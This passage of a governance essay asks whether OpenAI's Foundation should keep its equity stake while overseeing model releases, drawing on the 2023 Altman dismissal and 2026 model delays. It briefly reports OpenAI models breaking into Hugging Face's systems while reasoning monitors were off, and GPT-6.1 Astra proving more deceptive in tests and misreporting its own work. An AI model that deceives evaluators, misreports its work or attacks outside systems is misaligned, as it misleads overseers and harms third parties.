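The $14 billion also overstates the pressure on the Foundation's budget. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. After a 10 percent fall, the Foundation's shares would still be worth $126 billion, five times that commitment. They would still cover it unless they lost more than 82 percent of their value.

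A conscientious director might still find the loss hard to accept. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, $14 billion could save 2.8 million lives. The director would have to weigh those lives against a danger that the company's researchers may think unlikely. Removing the stake would spare the director this comparison.

### What a split would leave in place

Directors would keep their own investments and jobs. Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, for example, would still own shares in Cerebras, which sells chips to OpenAI. Outside interests can also work against the company. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, which in February 2023 launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reported testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that he then supported removing D'Angelo from the board or excluding him from some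 of its business. A ban on owning OpenAI shares would not address that kind of conflict.

Financial dependence is the easiest kind to remove, because a company of OpenAI's size could endow an independent staff at little cost. Dependence on managers for information is much harder. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain. It found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the tests involved. Whoever owned the shares, an overseer that relied on managers' reports could not have learned of the models' role before the managers did.

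The company would also still need capital. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified in May 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed. OpenAI has also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and a model earns no revenue to pay for them while its release is delayed. An overseer who thinks the mission requires a strong OpenAI must therefore care whether investors will keep supplying money.

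A modest fall in value would not by itself cut off that money. If OpenAI were worth $539 billion, it could raise $50 billion by selling new shares that made up about 8.5 percent of the company after the sale. If its value first fell by 10 percent, the new shares would have to make up about 9.3 percent. The greater danger is that investors might refuse to buy any shares, which could force the overseer to choose between releasing the model and letting the company run short of cash.

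So far, the need to raise money has not prevented OpenAI from making costly decisions. In September 2026 it delayed its listing, paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems. But OpenAI's managers made these decisions while they could still expect to raise money. An overseer might find it harder to impose a delay on managers who were short of money.

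Employees who own stock would still lose money from a delay, but that does not always make them oppose one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Owning shares evidently did not stop them from speaking up, though objecting to one model is easier than accepting a long halt that threatens the company.

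A charity without votes can still press the company for money. Bosch's charity discusses its expected dividend with the company's managers, and Triodos Bank's receipt-holders forced changes on the office that held their votes. A charity with $140 billion in OpenAI shares would have as much reason to dislike a fall in the share price as the Foundation does now. It could reduce its dependence on that price by selling its shares and investing elsewhere.

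### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI has already had directors with votes and no equity. In November 2023 its nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The three independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were D'Angelo, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat, and no investor could outvote the directors.

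On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman of the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, supported his return. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

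On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley left the board.

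On one reading, the directors failed because they had votes but no economic weight. They could dismiss the chief executive, but they had no money to offer investors and no way to keep the staff. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft could offer them jobs and the computing power to continue their work. The employees' letter also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is defensible in principle for a nonprofit with a safety mission, but coming from people who had no shares to lose, it was likely to alarm anyone whose job and savings depended on the company.

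Others blame the directors for preparing poorly and failing to explain themselves. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the directors acted in good faith but hurriedly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and did not expect to destabilise the company. They might have kept more support if they had published their evidence, spoken to Microsoft first and chosen a successor who agreed with them.

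The second reading explains why the directors lost support so fast. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a chairman ready and a public explanation when it replaced much of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, and it prevailed. But Novo Nordisk's employees had no offer to move together to a richer company. Even a well-prepared OpenAI board would have had to deal with Microsoft's offer, and owning a quarter of OpenAI would not have made that offer go away. A large shareholder with cash as well as stock might have reassured staff by promising to finance the company or buy their shares.

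The directors, who held no shares in OpenAI, put its $86 billion valuation at risk by dismissing Altman, as supporters of separation would predict, but they could not make their decision last. The case is an imperfect test of separation because the nonprofit itself had an economic interest in OpenAI. Transformer explains that, under the structure at the time, profits above a cap on investors' returns would have gone to the nonprofit. WilmerHale also found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products, so they were not trying to delay a model.

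### Delays by people with a stake

The OpenAI Foundation now has a much larger and more direct stake than the nonprofit had in 2023, but its committee has still slowed the company down. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified about the committee's requests for delay. Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich themselves. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman gave testimony suggesting that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

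Kolter gave a more favourable account, in which the committee made two formal requests and met no resistance. The jury later sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

The two requests show that an overseer with a $140 billion stake can still ask for a delay. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers. If each request delayed OpenAI by a week, the Foundation risked little by making it. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

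It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's October launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe to release. OpenAI also gave up less than "cancelled" suggests, because it planned to build later versions on the same underlying model.

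Anthropic's best-known delay came from a major shareholder. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost him about $2 billion on paper. The sacrifice may have been small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

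| Decision | Who took or announced it | Their financial stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | nonprofit board | none for the three independent directors | Altman back within five days |
| Two delay requests, disclosed in 2026 | Foundation's safety committee | Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI | no resistance, according to Kolter |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's managers | many employees own stock | company withheld the model |
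| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Dario Amodei | about $20 billion in shares | at least six weeks |

These cases do not isolate the effect of ownership, because they differ in too many other ways. The 2023 directors dismissed a popular chief executive, while the later decisions affected a model or a training run. By September 2026 OpenAI had also had several embarrassing security incidents, which gave even a purely commercial management reason to be careful. Shareholders lose money when a model causes a disaster, so their interests sometimes coincide with the mission. Testing the effect of separation requires a case in which caution costs shareholders money, even after accounting for the accidents it might prevent.

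The two chief executives also don't differ in the way their personal ownership would suggest. Altman reportedly took no equity in the 2025 restructuring, while Amodei has a fortune in Anthropic shares, but both called for slower development in September 2026. Such a call puts a company at less of a disadvantage than delaying alone would, because a general slowdown would also hold back competitors.

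### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI's directors have a legal duty to ignore stockholders' interests when making safety and security decisions, which might achieve some of what a split would. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the directors must disregard its $140 billion stake as well as the shares held by Microsoft and employees.

In this respect the duty goes further than a split, which would remove only the overseer's own stake. The duty also requires no transfer of property and leaves the Foundation's income intact. Its weakness is that directors still know what a delay would cost. Conflict-of-interest rules often require people with a stake in a decision to step aside, because a promise to ignore the money is hard to check. A director who wanted to protect the share price could judge a model's test results good enough without mentioning the price.

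The duty also depends on how directors understand the mission. Taylor wrote that both the business and the Foundation would advance it, and that a more successful company would give the Foundation more money for philanthropy. A director could therefore argue that a delay harms the mission by reducing future grants. The company's valuation would then affect a decision that the rule was meant to keep it out of. The attorneys general could answer that the Foundation's wealth is the kind of stockholder interest directors must ignore. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating that directors may not count lost grants as a harm when they judge a model's safety.

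Another gap is that a director barred from protecting stockholders' wealth might still reasonably say that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission if it runs out of money. The director could then take a fall in the company's value into account because it threatens the next round of funding, even though the loss to investors is irrelevant.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. It notes that agents crashed an internal server on 4 July and that OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. These events are better evidence of poor judgement than of putting stockholders first, since engineers can take risks out of curiosity or overconfidence. Because these motives are hard to tell apart, there is a reason to remove financial interests where possible as well as forbid directors to consider them.

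### The case for leaving the stake with the overseer

OpenAI's leaders present the Foundation's stake as an advantage. It gives the Foundation money for medical research and technical work on AI risks, and the amount grows if the company succeeds. A body that held only votes could block a dangerous model but could not pay for defences against models that other companies release.

This argument supports giving the Foundation money, but does not show that the money should stay in OpenAI shares. The Foundation could sell its shares gradually and spend or reinvest the proceeds. It would give up any future gains on those shares, which could be very large, for an income that would not fall whenever OpenAI slowed down.

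Not every grant clearly advances the mission, either. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain says that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support it with company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from its own budget, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and added little to the mission.

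An overseer with a large fortune can also be distracted by the work of giving it away. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer Molo said in his closing argument that grant-making had become the main work of the Foundation's employees. Molo was arguing for Musk, who lost, but the Foundation's known hires fit his description. An overseer whose only asset was its votes would have fewer distractions.

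The other argument is that a stake gives an overseer more authority with investors and employees. When the Foundation orders a delay, it shares the loss, so investors have less reason to think it is careless with their money. The three independent directors in 2023 could not offer that reassurance. At OpenAI, this would help most in a crisis, when the overseer has to persuade employees to stay and investors to keep funding the company.

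But the incentive that reassures investors is the same one that separation is meant to remove. Investors trust an owner because they expect it to avoid unnecessary losses, but if the potential loss is large enough, the owner may avoid necessary ones too. A smaller stake might keep some of the credibility. If the Foundation sold nine-tenths of its shares, a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost it $1.4 billion instead of $14 billion, which investors would still see as a considerable loss. At the 2025 valuation, and before any costs or discount on the sale, the Foundation would also have well over $100 billion in other assets to fund grants or help the company through a delay.

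### Evidence that would decide between the two views

The clearest test would be for the Foundation to sell most of its shares while keeping the same committee and its power to stop a release. If the committee then requested longer or costlier delays for models with similar test results, that would suggest the stake had discouraged it from doing so before. If its decisions did not change, the stake probably mattered less than the members' information and judgement.

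Better records could help even without a sale. The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to publish annual reports on its mission. These could include each delay the committee requested, the test results behind it and its expected cost. If the committee was strict when delay was cheap and lenient when it was expensive, that would suggest its decisions depended on the company's valuation, particularly if the dangers were similar. Once OpenAI was listed, outsiders could estimate the cost of a delay from how its share price moved.

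Anthropic offers the opposite test, because its trustees own no shares. Suppose outside evaluators found a serious danger in a profitable model and Anthropic's managers still wanted to release it. If the trustees replaced directors to stop the release, they would show that people without a stake can act against the company's financial interest. If they did nothing, they might have been timid, poorly informed or in honest disagreement with the evaluators, so their reasons would matter as much as the outcome.

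The response of employees and investors would then show whether such a decision could last. If a well-prepared and well-explained delay stayed in place despite a large fall in the share price, poor preparation would look like a more likely cause of the failure in 2023. If employees threatened to leave again and the founders joined them in overruling the trustees, the case for an overseer with its own money would be much stronger.
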